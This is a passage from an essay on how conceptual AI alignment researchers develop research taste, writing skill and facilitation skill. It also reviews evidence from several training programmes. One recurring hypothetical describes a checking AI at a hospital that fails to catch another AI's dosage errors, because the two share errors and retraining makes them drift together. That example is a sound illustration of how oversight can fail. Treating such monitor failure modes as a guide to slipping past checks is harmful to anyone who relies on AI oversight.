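| Predict a mentor's answer and reasons before hearing them | A comparison within minutes | The mentor may be wrong |
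| Predict a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them | A check against what the researchers did and found | Failed projects rarely become papers |

Students get the most examples to learn from by predicting a mentor's answers. A student who does this five times a week can compare about 250 predictions a year with the mentor's answers, but finishes only one project in that time. When the answers differ, Nanda recommends that the student restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. This can teach the student a consideration that also applies to other decisions.

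Watching other people try your ideas can provide some of the missing evidence about abandoned projects. In *my research logfile*, Carlini looks back at old notes on research ideas, mostly about attacks on machine-learning systems. He pursued only about one in five of the ideas he had thought good enough to write down, so if he had learned only from his own projects, he would not have found out how the rest turned out.

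A teacher could build a similar exercise from ARC's records. Students would read an ELK proposal without ARC's reply, predict whether it survives, and name the part most likely to fail. They could do several in an afternoon. The exercise would train only their judgement about which ideas survive.

*Two rules for good research taste* is more sceptical, arguing that taste is tacit knowledge which nobody can pass on effectively without direct experience. The essay still describes some patterns in good and bad problems, so it does not treat explanation as useless. Nanda also thinks experience is essential, and differs from the essay mainly over how much of it a mentor's judgements can replace. Neither account compares people who did such exercises with people who did not. Olah thinks the exercises helped him and occasionally people he mentored, but he calls his post a rough note.

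### Learning the mentor instead of the truth

Suppose a mentor judges ideas correctly 70% of the time, and a student learns to give the mentor's answer 90% of the time. If the student's mismatches are random, the student is right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. Perfect imitation would raise this only to 70%. The student also wouldn't notice the mentor's errors, because repeating them earns full marks. With no failed experiments to expose these errors, a theorist might repeat them for a whole career.

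AI safety researchers often disagree about which research is worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored AI-written proposals for safety experiments. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals on the same question matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

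Pairs of researchers then discussed the proposals and revised their scores. Researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with people outside their pair 68% of the time, compared with 49% across all confidence levels. When confident researchers also scored one proposal at least two points higher than another on a five-point scale, agreement was 83%, though this is based on only 19 comparisons. The proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, so many of those compared may have been close in quality. A mentor's strong reactions may therefore be much more informative than small differences in the mentor's scores.

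In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and experiments could in principle settle some of those. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, or combined them differently. A student who learns from one mentor picks up that mentor's weights along with their knowledge, and may not notice which is which.

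Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher whom Olah quotes, thinks most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Olah sees truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be quoted. As a precaution, a student could ask two mentors from different schools of thought to rate the same list. Their disagreements would show the student which judgements need an argument.

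### Does taste pass from mentor to student?

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied 92 scientists who had won Nobel prizes for work done in the United States by 1972. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), she reports that 48 of them had worked under older laureates as students, postdocs or junior colleagues. In interviews, laureates often said they had gained standards of work and a sense of which problems were important from these mentors, more than knowledge.

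This fits the idea that masters pass on taste, but Zuckerman also stressed that promising students sought out the best scientists, who could choose among them. Her study doesn't separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the training. Past laureates can also nominate candidates, which could help a former student win without improving the student's judgement.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) dealt with selection more directly, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared students whose mentors later won a prize with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but did not win one. The students had trained before the prize, so its prestige could not have attracted them. Students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become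 scientific stars.

The most successful students tended to study original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. This is some evidence that students don't just copy their mentors' preferences, and it is what we would expect if mentors passed on a general ability to choose problems.

However, matching can only account for what the records contain. Future prizewinners may be unusually good at spotting promising students, who would have succeeded elsewhere too. The mentor's later fame could also have given students opportunities. And prizes reflect what a scientific community admires, so if most people in a field share a mistake, a student could win one for skilled work based on that mistake.

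### Training AI models to predict success

An AI model can read about far more finished projects than any student. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers, along with test results showing which worked better. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers. The experimenter in the table above would need 1,500 years to see that many outcomes. On 1,585 newer pairs, the model picked the better method 77% of the time, compared with about 51% before the extra training.

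Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Some of the gain could therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement.

Twenty-five experts also judged 45 difficult pairs of ideas about language processing, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, though luck could explain its lead over a coin toss. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement and may do better on a project they have considered for weeks, but years of experience did not make them reliable at this task.

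Training on the outcome alone worked much better than training on explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in writing before answering, using its own earlier explanations that had led to correct answers, its accuracy was only 48%. They suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound, since the untrained model was close to guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports more success with a different training method that produced coherent explanations. Its small models also predicted benchmark winners better than leading general-purpose models.

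In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their larger main model chose the more-cited paper from titles and abstracts 69.7% of the time before training and 82.7% after it. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% without this training. On papers published after the training period, the trained model scored 83.1%.

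Training on computer science papers alone raised accuracy in mathematics from 79.9% to 83.3%, while training on all fields raised it to 89.7%. So about a third of the gain carried over from computer science, although the narrower training set was presumably smaller too. Nanda says taste often translates poorly between fields, and this result is roughly what one would expect if some of it does.

Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that their citation predictor scored highly. Three other language models picked its ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. But nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues' follow-up showed that ideas can be rated very differently once they are carried out.

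*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people in four areas of computing went on to do. The AI systems fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions people worked on than at turning these into the specific approaches people chose.

### What would count as success in conceptual research?

The models learned a useful part of research taste from other people's papers, which is strong evidence that taste doesn't come only from doing research oneself. But that part is narrow. The models chose between ideas that someone had already written down, and were scored against later test results or citation counts. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers aimed at rethinking or understanding a topic, because these had no benchmark result to predict.

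Conceptual papers have citations, so someone could train a similar model on alignment research, but it would predict influence. A proposal that everybody cites because it is wrong in an instructive way would count as a success, and so would a false assumption that the whole field shares. Tong and colleagues' predictor also got better at predicting which papers attract attention online, which is evidence that it learned something general about popularity.

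Expert ratings are another possible target. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's own ratings and uses it to score ideas. This could help researchers find ideas they will like, but predicting a researcher's ratings perfectly would not be evidence that the researcher is right. Baig and colleagues instead kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. But the comparisons cover only experimental proposals, and they measure agreement with ten researchers.

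*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of arguments about questions with no accessible answer, in areas such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Like Carlsmith, Cooper and colleagues think people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080 on a measure where zero is perfect and random ranking scores 0.173. However, one person rated 946 of the critiques, so a model trained on them could learn her preferences, just as a student can learn a mentor's. The ratings also cover only whether an objection succeeds, so they don't show whether a question was worth a year of research.

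Researchers could create some of the missing outcomes by writing down predictions when they start a project. For example, they might predict that nobody will find a counterexample within three months, or that another group will use their definition within two years. Both predictions can be clearly scored, and with enough like them, a student or an AI model could practise on real cases. The prediction that ELK contains most of the difficulty of alignment is much harder to score, because nobody has specified what observation would show that it was wrong.

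## Writing and helping others state their ideas

People who rate a research proposal see only what its writer managed to put on the page. In Baig and colleagues' study, some disagreements between researchers arose because one of them had misread a proposal. Clear writing matters a great deal in conceptual research because readers often have only the text, with no device to try out or data to re-analyse.

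Writing serves three purposes in conceptual alignment research. It helps writers find out what they think, because putting a vague thought into a sentence means settling details it left open. It lets others check an idea and point to any step that fails. It also passes the idea on to people who did not help work it out. A text can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Private notes may settle a question for their writer but be useless to anyone else, and a popular article can spread an idea without stating it precisely enough to refute.

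### A concrete case before the abstract claim

Suppose a researcher writes, "A second AI that checks the first makes a system safer, because every mistake has to get past both of them." It is hard to see anything wrong with this.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth recommends putting a concrete example before every abstract idea, both across a whole piece and within single sentences. So the researcher starts again: "A doctor's handwritten note asks for 1.0 milligrams of a drug. The first AI misses the decimal point and prescribes 10. The second AI checks the prescription and..."

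The researcher has to decide what the second AI sees to finish that sentence. If it sees only the prescription, and 10 milligrams is a normal dose for other patients, it will approve the mistake. If it also sees the note, the result depends on whether it misses the same decimal points as the first AI. Suppose each AI misreads one note in 100. Both will misread about one note in 10,000 if their errors are unrelated, but one in 100 if they misread the same notes, in which case the second AI catches none of the first one's mistakes.

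The original sentence left out the premise that the second AI has the information it needs and makes different mistakes from the first. Writing this premise down shows the researcher what they are claiming, lets a critic check it by giving both AIs the same notes, and gives a newcomer something to picture.

Wentworth calls giving examples first probably the most valuable writing tool he uses, though he admits he is often too lazy to do it. In his workshop, an editor reads a draft only for abstract statements and asks the writer to put an example before each one. He thinks this order suits how people's brains work, but he reports no test of this. Whether the method works also depends on the example. If the researcher had chosen a prescription for a thousand times the normal dose, the second AI would have caught it and the missing premise would have gone unnoticed.

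### What a facilitator does

Some people have a promising idea but can't write even a flawed first sentence about it. According to Wentworth, Soares claims that turning a vague intuition into a rigorous argument takes at most two people, the second of whom is a facilitator, though Wentworth says he hasn't asked Soares whether he would endorse this description. Wentworth's conjecture workshop puts this role into practice.

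At a minimum, the facilitator listens, like the "duck" in the framing exercise. A skilled facilitator also asks for examples and restates the idea, but doesn't steer the conversation, suggest solutions or point out ways the idea could fail. Wentworth's reason is that vague intuitions are brittle, and a listener can easily replace one with a different idea by accident.

For example, suppose a theorist has a hunch that the two hospital AIs will "drift together". The hunch is about retraining, though the theorist can't yet say so. The hospital keeps retraining the second AI on prescriptions that have passed its checks, so it gradually learns to accept the first AI's mistakes. A helpful colleague might suggest that the AIs will drift together because both learned to read from the same notes. This is a good point, so the theorist may accept it and start building on it, without noticing the retraining.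 A facilitator who instead asked what happens at the hospital in the first month, and then in the sixth, would give the theorist a chance to notice it.

Restating an idea carries some of the same risk, because every restatement includes the listener's guess about what the speaker meant. The listener can reduce this risk by asking the speaker to correct the restatement. The rule against raising objections has to be temporary, since someone must eventually criticize the idea. The facilitator's job is to make sure the critic responds to the idea the theorist actually had.

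### Is distillation the same skill?

Wentworth calls someone who both writes distillations and facilitates conversations a "distillitator". The name comes from Eli Tyre, who had in mind people who write distillations and run "double crux" conversations, in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. Wentworth argues that both jobs rely mainly on the skill of picturing what another person is talking about and keeping that picture matched to theirs. Facilitators ask for examples to correct their own picture, while distillers give examples to help readers form one.

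This seems right about what the jobs have in common, but the differences could matter too. A facilitator who misunderstands can ask another question, while a distiller has to predict where a stranger will misunderstand. Distillers must also decide what to leave out and in what order to explain the rest. Facilitators have to hold back their own ideas, which some excellent explainers may find difficult. One could test the claim by training people only in facilitation and checking whether strangers understand their written explanations better afterwards. Wentworth supports the claim by analyzing the two jobs, not with such a test.

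### Three writing exercises

The reader's-mental-picture exercise gives a writer some of the feedback that a facilitator gets. The writer shares a draft with a partner, who describes what they picture as they read, and the writer compares this with the picture they intended. If the partner imagines the second AI reading the doctor's note when the writer meant it to see only the prescription, the writer finds out within a paragraph. Rohan reports in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that the exercise showed him things he wasn't explaining properly.

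The drafts came from a week-long assignment. Participants chose a mathematical concept they didn't yet understand as a whole, though they knew what the individual words meant, and wrote a distillation of it. Rohan thought this was a very good prompt, but he spent most of his time learning how transformers (the networks behind language models) work and did not finish the piece.

In the hook workshop, participants write several versions of a post's first few sentences, swap them with a partner for feedback, and revise. The opening should give a concrete picture of the subject and show why it is interesting.

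Another exercise is to read a great paper and take notes only on the writing. Participants choose Claude Shannon's paper introducing information theory, Alan Turing's on how patterns form in living things, or one of Einstein's from 1905, and compare it with modern papers and their own work. Wentworth chose these papers because their unusual success probably required great communication. A commenter who tried the exercise in a different course didn't find it very useful. From Einstein they learned mostly obvious things, such as describing one idea per paragraph and defining the symbols in equations. They suspected there are better models, perhaps textbooks or more casual writing.

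I think the choice of papers is a weakness. They may have succeeded because of their ideas and despite their prose, and a reader who sees only successful papers can't tell which features helped. The reader would learn more by comparing two explanations of the same idea, one of which people understood much better.

### Learning by writing, and learning to write

There is good evidence that writing about a subject helps people learn it, at least in schools. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020), by Steve Graham and colleagues, combined 56 experiments. Pupils who wrote about the material learned 0.30 standard deviations more than pupils who spent the same time on it with less writing or none. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary for teachers, gives a total of 6,235 pupils and a confidence interval of 0.20 to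 0.41.

Clearing House Unterricht reports a gain of 0.42 when pupils wrote arguments and 0.34 when they wrote informational texts. But only seven studies used arguments, and the difference could easily be chance.

In one experiment, 73 tenth-graders in four classes wrote a 500-word textbook explanation of a biotechnology topic for younger students. Two of the classes then also wrote a newspaper article on it, while the other two did ordinary classwork. Eight weeks later, the students who had written twice were ahead by about one standard deviation, though with so few classes, some of that gap could reflect differences between the classes.

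These results support assignments like Rohan's, in which the writer has to understand an existing concept. They are weaker evidence that writing helps people work out what they think about an open question, because the pupils wrote about settled material and a test could show whether they had understood it.

Estimates of how much teaching improves writing vary widely. *Writing Approaches in Years 3 to 13 Evidence Review* included only school studies with good control groups and tests that weren't designed by the teachers, researchers or programme developers. Across 14 studies, the average gain was 0.18 standard deviations. *Improving writing skills of students in Turkey* (2022) pooled 77 experiments, from primary school to college, and found an average gain of 1.39. The schools and programmes differ, but a nearly eightfold gap suggests that the way researchers run these studies strongly affects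 the results.

The evidence for adults is thinner. *Impact of Performing Medical Writing/Publishing Workshops* (2024) found 45 reports on workshops for medical researchers. The pooled gain in participants' knowledge was not statistically significant, and none of the reports measured the workshops' impact in a valid, reliable way. The best estimate for college students may come from *Meta-analysis of College Writing Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a project described on the US Institute of Education Sciences website. The project is expected to include 200 to 300 studies and runs until June 2027.

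In *Doctoral writing workshops*, Sarnecka, Silva and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first randomized trial of a writing programme for doctoral students. They assigned 32 students to take a 30-hour workshop either immediately or after a five-week wait. Students wrote together, discussed readings on structure and style, planned their research and commented on each other's drafts.

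Afterwards, students enjoyed writing more and made more plans. The shortest period in which they felt they could write usefully fell from about 42 minutes to 17. Their confidence that they could describe their research to non-experts rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

But independent raters did not find that the students' writing had improved. Scores for their research statements fell slightly because many students had started with a polished statement from a fellowship application, and the workshop made them more likely to write a new one. Entirely new statements scored 12.5 points lower than the originals on a scale of about 49. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the students' first drafts were getting better. Sarnecka and colleagues expect improvements over a longer period, but their evidence is anecdotal.

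### When good ideas come in bad prose

Wentworth thinks theory skill is the hardest kind to recognize when recruiting a team, especially when the person is bad at explaining things, which he says is usually the case. A recruiter can see machine learning experience on a résumé and ask a distiller for writing samples, but an aspiring theorist's best evidence is an idea, which the recruiter has to work out from a poor explanation.

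*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) tested how much the writing in economics papers affects economists' judgments of them. Professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by doctoral students, making it easier to read while the student checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists then rated ten papers each, five originals and five edited ones, without knowing about the editing. They rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher for overall quality and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The effect was larger for papers that were badly written before editing.

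The economists typically spent about five minutes on a paper, so the quality of the writing might affect careful readers less. A much smaller experiment in 1980, which used the conclusions of four management papers, suggested that better writing made experts think less of the work. Feld and colleagues had more papers, professional editors and a stronger design, so their result deserves more weight.

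Writing quality affects attempts to measure the components of research separately. Writing experts judged the edited papers to be 0.6 standard deviations better written, so one standard deviation of writing quality corresponded to about a third of a standard deviation of apparent academic quality. If written tests of critique and taste work the same way, two unrelated abilities would appear to correlate at about 0.11 (one third squared) because the same person wrote both answers. This distortion is small, but it could be larger in alignment, where judges have no results tables. It also works in the opposite direction from measurement noise, which makes related abilities look more distinct than they are.

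### Does AI help reveal the idea or hide the muddle?

AI writing assistants could remove this distortion by giving every theorist a competent editor. Some evidence for this comes from hiring. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which writing assistance that corrected job seekers' résumés, without generating text, led to more hiring by making the résumés clearer.

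The danger is that AI systems can also do the researcher's thinking. A language model asked to improve the sentence about the hospital might well add "provided that the two systems make different mistakes". The text would then show a better understanding than the researcher has, and a reader couldn't tell whether the researcher or the model had noticed the gap.

Something like this may already be affecting scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints. Researchers produced more papers after they started using language models, and the increase was especially large among those likely to be writing in a second language. Among papers written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were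 less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

The study suggests that polished, complicated prose is no longer a sign of careful work. Clear writing may still be a good sign, because long words and sentences measure complexity, which is often the opposite of clarity. The study can't show that AI caused the reversal, and its data end in June 2024, before much more capable models arrived.

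Employers face a similar problem. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that on Freelancer, an online marketplace for freelance work, applicants who put in more effort used to write stronger proposals. Among applicants using the platform's AI tool, proposals were stronger on average than before, but those who put in more effort tended to submit weaker ones. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on the same platform began to give less weight to cover letters, with no detectable effect on wages or on how many jobs were filled. Those employers had other information about applicants, whereas someone assessing a newcomer to conceptual research may have only the text.

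Whether AI help also weakens the writer's own thinking seems to depend on how people use it:

- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI learned more about a topic, and later wrote better essays about it, apparently without AI.
- *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) added a planning stage before AI-assisted writing. Essays improved, but took 28 minutes instead of 16.
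- In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), students who used prompts for ideas tended to write stronger arguments, while those who kept asking the AI for new drafts wrote weaker ones. Weaker students may simply have asked for more drafts.
- In *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), two groups of more than 300 computing students wrote two essays each. Using AI for the second did not predict its score once the researchers took the first into account.

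Teaching people to write with an AI may not make them better writers without one. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) pooled 33 studies of automated feedback, from spelling checkers to ChatGPT, and found an average improvement of 0.36 standard deviations among secondary school and university students. Little of this improvement carried over to new writing tasks, and the effect of ChatGPT's feedback was not statistically significant.

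The students in these studies wrote about topics where a teacher could judge their work. Unclear thinking is easier to miss in alignment, so assessors would do well to talk to the writer. They could ask what the second AI sees, or what happens if the hospital replaces it with a copy of the first. Questions like these, which a facilitator would also ask, give a poor writer with a good idea a fair chance, while someone who has only approved an AI's wording will struggle to answer. Researchers could also use such interviews to test AI assistance. They would collect each person's own draft and an AI-edited version, have different judges rate the two, and see which ratings better predict how well the person explains the idea in conversation.

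## Training programmes and their results

Programmes that train conceptual alignment researchers mostly last between three weeks and three months, and they differ a lot in what they try to teach. *MATS Models* describes the workshops on single skills that Wentworth ran in 2022. That year, the alignment company Conjecture also hosted Refine, an incubator for people to develop their own research agendas, and PIBBSS brought in researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy. Dovetail pays fellows to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. AFFINE gave people a month to think about the alignment problem as a whole, and Iliad teaches an intensive course in the mathematics behind alignment research.

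| Programme | Aim | Length | Participants | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's training, 2022 | Single research skills | Three weeks, within a three-month programme | About 15 | Participants' reactions |
| Refine, 2022 | New research agendas | Three months | 5 | A verdict on each participant, and a leaving survey |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | Research linking other fields to alignment | 12 weeks | 20 | Their own count of who made progress, and a survey of mentors |
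| Dovetail, 2024–25 | Results in agent foundations | Three months, later extended | 4 | The posts that fellows wrote |
| AFFINE, 2026 | Framing the alignment problem | One month | 30 | Self-ratings a month later |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | Mathematical foundations | Four weeks | 16 | Course content and early impressions |

None of these reports compares participants with similar people who did not take part.

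### Single skills in three weeks

Wentworth's programme comes closest to treating research ability as a set of skills, because participants practised only one or a few of them in each workshop. *MATS Models* puts the training period at only three weeks, and Wentworth did not expect anyone to master everything. He formed teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", because he finds it hard to recruit people who are strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing. He encouraged team members to try each other's jobs, but each person had to make sure their own got done.

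Teams like these may be a good way to do research, but they make it harder to tell what each member learned, because a strong experimentalist could make up for a theorist who gained nothing from the workshops.

Wentworth doesn't know whether the skills last. He thinks it would take about a year to produce researchers with his own range of skills, and that the year would include much more technical study and long attempts at unsolved problems. He suggests that framing exercises for every relevant concept might provide 80% of the value of that technical study. But someone would have to do all of the study first to write the exercises.

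Thomas Larsen's career shows how hard it is to tell how much a training programme contributed to a participant's later work. He trained with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Soares the following winter, and MATS quotes him as saying that the programme gave him a much deeper understanding of the alignment problem. He then worked at MIRI, founded an advocacy organization, and now does research at the AI Futures Project. Much of this career would not show up in a count of conceptual papers. He would appear in a count of influential alumni, but he might have had the same career without the training.

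### Three months to find a new direction

Refine began with two weeks of reading and discussion about how science makes progress. Participants then spent ten weeks developing ideas, getting feedback, writing up the results and starting again. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, thought newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's way of seeing the problem. He therefore acted as a generalist mentor to all five participants and tried not to steer them towards any existing agenda.

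In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its target of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it was more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Together they published about 25 posts.

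Shimi gives three reasons for the zero:

- He advertised within the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so the applicants were too alike. He had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist.
- Each participant needed to improve in at least one trait he considers essential: eagerness to start on conceptual alignment, tolerance for the hardships of independent research, an ability to generate ideas, and an ability to learn from mistakes.
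- The programme mostly consisted of discussing two of his own topics and giving feedback. He would now begin with explicit exercises, attacks on existing models of alignment, and a tour of current research.

Shimi also reports that all five Refine participants finished with a deep model of the alignment problem. He bases this partly on feedback from several alignment researchers, though he acknowledges that some of it was negative. His report is weak evidence that Refine taught them that model. According to Conjecture's announcement, two of the five had already been deeply involved with the field, and two others had thought about it a lot on their own. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, had agreed to judge some of the participants' work, but the retrospective contains no ratings from them.

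In a later forum discussion, one commenter thought it was a bit harsh to judge Refine only by whether it produced new directions. The commenter argued that even a programme that does everything right would rarely produce one, and that its successes would mostly be variations on existing approaches. Someone else proposed asking established researchers whether participants were well on the way to promising new directions.

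A simple calculation supports the first commenter. If an excellent programme gave each participant a 10% chance of founding a new agenda, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five participants would found one. Zero successes out of five is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%.

The score also came only a few weeks after the programme ended. Four years later, one of the five, Linda Linsefors, was a mentor at AFFINE, and another, Gietelink Oldenziel, was posting announcements for Iliad. Both were contributing to training, which Refine's target did not count. Shimi came to doubt the target because creating new researchers leaves the hard questions about alignment to others. He decided to work on those questions directly and planned no further cohorts.

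Dovetail also found three months too short, although its fellows worked within an existing agenda. Its founder chose three people from 14 applicants and added one from an earlier project. The four fellows spent most of the three months getting up to speed. By mid-February he had paid for about 1,000 hours of work, or roughly six full-time weeks per fellow. The fellows had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. He thinks useful progress in agent foundations usually takes longer than three months, though he also blames his own leadership. Each fellow had a different project, and he could not keep up with the technical details of all of them.

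He extended the first fellowship by four months, and Dovetail's 2025 round offered ten weeks with a possible extension to a year. In a later cohort, according to Dovetail's list of closing talks, Santiago Cifuentes extended a published result that general agents contain models of their world. His version covers agents that behave partly at random and see only part of the world. The result is encouraging, but the later fellows were different people, so it cannot show how much the option of more time helped.

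PIBBSS, which now operates as PrincInt, recruited people who mostly had graduate-level research experience. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the 12-week fellowship began. The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, and that those with little research experience tended to struggle. They were less happy with how much of this progress was available for others to read. They suspected that academic incentives led fellows to aim for papers and so write fewer forum posts during the programme. Dovetail's founder has the opposite concern, that the alignment community publishes too few papers. A programme's output can therefore look good or bad depending on whether its organisers count papers or forum posts.

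### A month without required output

AFFINE's organisers think the demand for quick output is a problem. They argue that in an unsettled field, the only predictable way to produce something within a few months is to accept a framing too early and work inside it. So they invited thirty people to a country house near Prague for a month and did not ask them to produce anything.

Participants mostly taught each other. An app let them mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session. The organisers wanted to avoid relying on scarce mentors, and thought that explaining an idea forces people to rethink it. At first, participants did not believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them that the goal was ambitious theoretical work and that nobody expected significant progress within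 a month.

When the organisers surveyed participants a month later, they gave these average ratings out of 10:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Would you recommend AFFINE? | 9.1 |
| Effect on your model of the alignment problem | 8.6 |
| Long-term effect on your productivity | 8.0 |
| Long-term effect on your mental state | 8.1 |

On average, the participants were also still in touch with 7.3 other people from the seminar. But the organisers write that "the numbers don't matter" and warn that people who stare at such numbers start to optimize for them. They would rather measure how freely participants could think, but say they cannot. They mention how many whiteboards people filled as a sign of success.

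The organisers could have measured something closer to the original goal. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* gave the main purpose as helping newcomers deeply understand some large pieces of the problem. Each participant could have explained one of these pieces to a stranger on the first day and again on the last. This would have taken an hour or two and required no research, though it might have revived the worry about being judged.

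High ratings also barely distinguish one programme from another. Ament reports an average recommendation score of 8.75 for a weekend at UCLA in which 15 people worked on open theory problems. A month at AFFINE scored only slightly higher, which suggests that these scores don't measure how much people learned.

The organisers had been unsure about including people who work on governance, but those participants found AFFINE much more useful than governance events. The next seminar will start with the hard problems, add workshops on skills such as the builder-breaker exercise, and leave more unscheduled time. According to *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the original plan was for the seminar to lead into an 11-month fellowship, which still lacked funding in February 2026.

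Iliad's Intensive takes nearly the opposite approach. Students spend about six and a half hours a day on lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises, with a new module each day. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the April course, mainly for their mathematical expertise. Shimi, by contrast, had listed as an incorrect assumption the idea that good conceptual researchers need to master mathematics.

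Iliad's early impression was that students liked exercises, coding and variety. Iliad could measure learning quite easily, because the published course materials include exercises with solutions, according to Udell's announcement. It also runs a three-month mentored fellowship with PrincInt, and says that excellent performance in the Intensive can lead to a place in the fellowship. It could therefore check whether students who do best on the exercises later do the best research.

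### What results show without a comparison group

Someone willing to spend three months on alignment research would probably have learned some of it anyway. Without a comparison group, organisers have to estimate how much. PIBBSS's organisers believed that their 2022 fellowship made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had little or no previous exposure to AI risk. This is reasonable evidence that the fellowship introduced people to the field, but much weaker evidence that it made them better researchers.

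A programme's effect is easier to estimate when the outcome is very rare. Newcomers hardly ever produce a new research agenda within three months, so even without a comparison group, two clear successes at Refine would have suggested that Shimi had either taught the participants something or chosen them extremely well. Organisers also don't need a comparison group to learn that a plan is unrealistic. Dovetail's founder saw two groups spend about three months catching up, and can plan the next round accordingly.

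Mentors know more about participants' work than a satisfaction survey can show, but they are judging a programme they helped to run. At PIBBSS in 2022, eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. In 2024, PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher.

MATS, the programme that hosted Wentworth's training, has much more data, though most of its applicants are interested in experimental work. An analysis by MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. Mentors scored each fellow on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation, so these scores can't show which skills improved.

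MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. They most often mentioned increased research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. A résumé or reference can also lead to a research job without making anyone a better researcher, so employment figures combine the effects of teaching and reputation.

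Publication counts depend partly on the type of research and on how much time has passed since the programme. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship have published work from it, while Dovetail's first cohort had no papers. But many of Anthropic's fellows run experiments, which can produce a publishable result within months. In the MATS survey, 83% of 12 respondents from one cohort had published something since the programme, compared with 33% of 18 from a later cohort.

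### A trial by lottery

Organisers could create a comparison group from the people they already turn away. They would accept the strongest applicants as usual, reject those who are clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among those near the cut-off. The winners and losers of the draw would be alike on average in ability and motivation, so any later difference between them would be due to the programme or to chance.

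The lottery probably wouldn't lower quality much, because organisers can't predict performance very well. In the MATS analysis, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. These predictions were weak partly because the analysis only included people good enough to get in, but applicants near the cut-off are also similar to each other.

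Both groups would take a set of tests before the draw, at the end of the programme, and a year later.

| Component | Possible task | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Turn a worry into a question with a clear test of success | Expert ratings |
| Deconfusion | Find where an argument changes the meaning of a word | Answer key |
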